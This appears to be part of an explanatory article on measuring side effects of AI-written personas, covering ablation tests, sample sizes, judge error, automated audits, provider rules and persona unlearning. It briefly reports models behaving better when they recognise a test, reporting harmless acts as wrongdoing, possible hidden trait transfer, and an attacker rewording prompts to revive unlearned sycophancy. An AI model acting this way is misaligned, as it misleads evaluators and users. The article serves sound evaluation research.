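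Tracing catches unrequested traits stated in the text, such as the reviewer's belief in public embarrassment. It misses a character implied only by a combination of harmless facts, the writer model's influence on the wording, and habits the performing model already had.

### Remove the additions and compare

Next, the team tests the full profile and a version without the additions on the same questions. If the answers differ in ways that matter, it restores the additions and removes them one at a time to find the cause.

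Starting with single deletions would miss additions that can each produce the same effect alone. Suppose the reviewer accuses a programmer of dishonesty in 1% of reviews when the persona includes neither the hospital failure nor her suspicion of authors, and in 3% when it includes either or both. Deleting just one would leave the rate at 3%, so each would look harmless, but deleting both would lower it to 1%.

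A persona's motives and beliefs probably deserve attention first. When Jun and colleagues swapped the personal attributes of famous and invented characters, role-play scores moved by less than 0.2 points on PersonaGym and about one point on CoSER. Changing a character's morals moved the scores far more. But those scores measure how well a model plays a character, and irrelevant details can still affect the model's work, as names and favourite colours did in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' tests.

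Deleting a sentence also shortens the prompt and changes its wording, and either can alter the answers. The team can control for this by replacing the deleted sentence with a neutral one of similar length, and by checking how much paraphrasing a sentence changes the answers.

This step can reveal the effects of additions, even those no reader would have predicted, but not effects that come from the request itself. If the word "blunt" in the request makes the performing model cold, it does so in both versions, so comparing them won't reveal the problem.

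### Compare with a person's version and with no persona

The team needs other comparisons to find side effects of the request. Someone who has seen only the request writes a profile of about the same length, without help from a chatbot. The team then compares the model-written profile, the human-written one and no persona on tasks unrelated to the character. Linnea the librarian's biography looked harmless until researchers asked the persona for code. The team could test the reviewer with questions about medicine and money, a user in distress, and some requests she should refuse.

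If the model-written profile and the person-written one both make the answers worse, the cause is probably the requested traits or the use of any persona at all. If only the model-written one does, the cause is more likely to be the writer model's additions or wording. People add things too, so several people should each write a profile.

The team should keep its test questions separate from the ones it uses while revising the persona, or it will end up with a persona that passes those particular questions. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. For each persona, the researchers used 150 questions for development and kept 50 for testing. They paired each of the 50 with five new wordings of the persona prompt, which gave 250 test cases.

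Looking only at differences between conditions can hide a fault they all share, such as a performing model that flatters everyone, so the team should also check the rate in each condition. Short tests also miss behaviour that appears only after a trigger, late in a long conversation, or once an agent has edited its own file.

### Swap the writers and the performers

In the last step, several writer models answer the same request, and several performing models play the resulting personas. Each writer should produce perhaps ten profiles, since a single one could be unusual by chance.

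Suppose the team measures how often the reviewer gives way to a mistaken objection. These figures are invented:

| Author of the profiles | Performed by model A | Performed by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9% | 4% |
| Model B | 4% | 4% |
| People | 4% | 4% |

Model A gives way more often only when it plays characters it wrote itself, an extra effect of (9 − 4) − (4 − 4) = 5 percentage points. One would expect this if a trait passed through text between copies of the same model, as in subliminal learning. A more ordinary explanation is that a model may follow descriptions in its own style more closely. If model A's profiles had led to 9% with both performers, a hint in the profiles that any model can read would be a more likely explanation.

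This is the only step that could detect a signal that depends on a shared base model, but it needs four times as many answers as a single comparison. A difference between two differences has twice the variance of a single difference, so each cell needs twice as many answers, and there are four cells instead of two. The step also misses traits that all the writer models share, though the human-written profiles may reveal some of these.

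### How many answers are enough?

Suppose that 1% of answers are bad without the additions, and that the team wants to notice if the additions raise this to 3%. The usual formula for the number of answers in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.03,

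n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 765,

or about 770 answers per condition after rounding up. The team would expect about 8 bad answers in one condition and 23 in the other.

When bad answers are rare, detecting a tripling in their rate takes roughly 7.85 ÷ p₁ answers, where p₁ is the original rate. If a harm is ten times rarer, the test therefore needs ten times as many answers.

| Rise in bad answers | Answers per condition |
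|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 59 |
| 1% to 3% | 770 |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 7,800 |
| 0.01% to 0.03% | 78,500 |

A harm that occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations would happen about once a day in a companion app that holds 10,000 conversations a day. Testing whether a persona has tripled that rate takes 157,000 answers, which few teams will collect. If a team sees no bad answers in 770, the true rate could still be as high as 0.39% (with 95% confidence), or 39 bad answers a day in the same app.

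The team needs a larger sample if it collects several answers to each question, because answers to the same question resemble one another. Ten answers to one question therefore give less information than one answer to each of ten questions. If each question gets m answers and the correlation between them is ρ, the team should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.1, 765 becomes about 1,450. Writing more questions is therefore better than repeating a few.

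Testing many deletions also makes false alarms more likely. With 14 added sentences and a 5% risk on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, if the tests are independent. Dividing the 5% by 14 keeps the overall risk to at most 5%, but each version then needs nearly 1,400 answers, or about 21,000 in total for the full profile and the 14 shortened ones. This is another reason to remove all the additions together first.

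### Judges and automated audits

With this many answers, a model usually has to do the judging, and its mistakes matter most when bad answers are rare. Suppose the judge catches 90% of bad answers but also flags 2% of good ones. True rates of 1% and 3% would then be measured as 2.9% and 4.6%, and the team would need about 1,830 answers per condition. If people check every flagged answer and remove the flags from good ones, the team needs only about 850 per condition. People would have to read only 25 to 40 of those.

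The team also has to count replies that the judge can't score. Li, Shi and colleagues found that two methods for removing an impolite persona left the model with only 19 and 3 readable answers out of 250. The methods still scored well, at about 74 and 75 out of 100, because only the readable answers were scored. A persona that makes the model refuse half its tasks could look safe for the same reason.

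Automated audits search for problems that no one has written a test question for. Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, gives an auditor model a short description of a situation to explore. Over many turns, the auditor plays the user and simulates the results of any tools the tested model calls. A judge model then scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception or flattery. In the first published trial, Anthropic ran 111 such descriptions on 14 models. Some models tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as a company putting sugar in sweets.

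A team could run the same audit with and without its persona. This would test for behaviour that appears only over several turns, which the 770 single answers would miss. However, an auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, so its success rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see it. An audit is probably best used to find candidate problems, which the team can then measure on ordinary questions. The auditor, the judge and the writer may share blind spots, especially if they are versions of one model. The model playing the persona may also behave better if it recognises a test. If the team has access to the model's weights, it could also monitor persona vectors during the audit.

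### What to record and publish

*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews 63 peer-reviewed persona studies and presents a checklist based on the findings. The checklist covers the task, the population the personas represent, the source of the data, how realistic the experiment is, whether others can reproduce it, and how far the results generalise.

Many of the studies would do badly on it. Only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative, and 60% used settings unlike the way people really talk to a model. Although 70% linked to a code repository, some repositories held only a few example personas or incomplete scripts. Because of these gaps, Batzner and colleagues reviewed the papers instead of comparing the personas.

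Two of their recommendations apply directly to model-written personas. Researchers should disclose which parts a model wrote, and they should release every persona, not just examples or the generating prompt. Releasing every persona matters because a model can write different characters from the same prompt, so nobody can check a persona from its prompt alone.

The checklist is for research that simulates users, and it doesn't cover whether a persona has side effects. Batzner and colleagues also haven't shown that studies following it get more reliable results. The software team would need to add its original request, the names and versions of the models that write and perform the persona, and a record of every edit, all of which take almost no effort to keep.

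### The provider's limits

The performing model's developer also limits what a persona can do. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's rules for its models in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. A persona in a system prompt is a developer's instruction, so it ranks below OpenAI's boundaries and above the user's wishes.

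Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the absolute prohibitions and the order of authority essentially unchanged from the old version. Below the fixed rules are principles that a user can override explicitly, then guidelines that a user can override even by implication. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to roast them. A description of a cold, sarcastic character could presumably override a guideline about warmth without mentioning it.

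Controlling and reporting the side effects of an action used to be a fixed rule for agents, but users can now override it. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though he reports that Claude Opus found no practical difference.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets operators give Claude another name and personality. Operators may not use the persona to make Claude drop its principles, and Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The constitution compares Claude to an actor whose values stay the same in every role. Mowshowitz sees a growing contrast between this emphasis on character and OpenAI's rules of action.

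Neither document would do much to counter the reviewer's belief in public embarrassment. Humiliating a junior programmer is unkind, but it is much less serious than the harms that the firmest rules address, and the programmer never asked for a roast.

The rules also describe how developers want models to behave, which models don't always do. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In OpenAI's tests, which predate the October version, compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These overall rates show improvement since GPT-4o, but they don't show whether a persona makes compliance worse.

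### Removing a persona from the weights

Persona unlearning goes further and changes the model's weights so that prompts can no longer easily bring out a particular character. Li, Shi and colleagues tried it on five characters: sycophantic, hallucinating (confidently inventing facts), impolite, apathetic and evil. The model should still be able to describe such a character, but not act as one.

Their method, PACE, starts with 400 pairs of answers from the model. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, one in the unwanted persona and the other in a desirable opposite. The researchers derive a persona vector from these pairs. Training then changes how the model reads the unwanted prompt, before it writes a word. If s is the position along the vector under the unwanted prompt and s′ is the position under the desirable one, the training penalty is

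max(0, s − s′ + m),

where m is a safety margin. With s = 5, s′ = 2 and m = 1, the penalty is 4, and it disappears once s falls to 1. A second penalty keeps the rest of the activations pointing the way they do under the desirable prompt, so that the model still has a sensible answer to give.

The table shows how strongly three open models expressed each persona when prompted to, before and after PACE. A score of 100 means the persona dominates every answer.

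| Persona | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 96.4 → 0.0 | 99.5 → 20.4 | 99.8 → 22.1 |
| Hallucinating | 86.9 → 6.4 | 94.8 → 5.8 | 92.1 → 24.5 |
| Impolite | 96.3 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 0.0 |
| Apathetic | 58.8 → 0.0 | 78.5 → 0.0 | 66.6 → 0.0 |
| Evil | 35.9 → 0.0 | 16.6 → 2.4 | 73.1 → 2.2 |

The scores before unlearning measure how far a prompt can steer each model. Ordinary post-training gave Llama and Qwen some resistance to an evil persona, but it gave none of the three models much resistance to a sycophantic one. A persona written for a real product is also much more likely to be sycophantic than evil.

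PACE can make models worse at other tasks. The average score on four tests of general ability changed by between +0.8 and −5.7 points, and some individual scores fell much further. Removing impoliteness lowered Llama's score on a test of following instructions by 10.5 points and Gemma's MMLU score by 13.9. Removing hallucination made both models' answers noticeably worse in quality, perhaps because a model that has learned not to invent details gives less information.

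The unwanted personas also partly came back when an attacker model wrapped the questions in new text. It did this five times for each question, and the researchers counted the worst of Llama's five answers. The sycophancy score rose from 0.5 to 24.5 and the hallucination score from 9.5 to 29.5, while impoliteness stayed at zero. In one example, Gemma 4 31B, a larger model, still praised a user's poorly reasoned choice of mortgage after unlearning.

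A language model did all the judging, and each result comes from a single training run. Li, Shi and colleagues did not test whether further fine-tuning restores the personas. That is a serious gap because they developed the method for open models, which anyone can fine-tune.

For the code reviewer, unlearning would help only if the team ran an open model and already knew which trait to remove. Unlearning impoliteness might also leave the model unable to play a blunt reviewer. Li, Shi and colleagues say that unlearning should leave unrelated personas intact, but they tested only the desirable opposite of each persona they removed.
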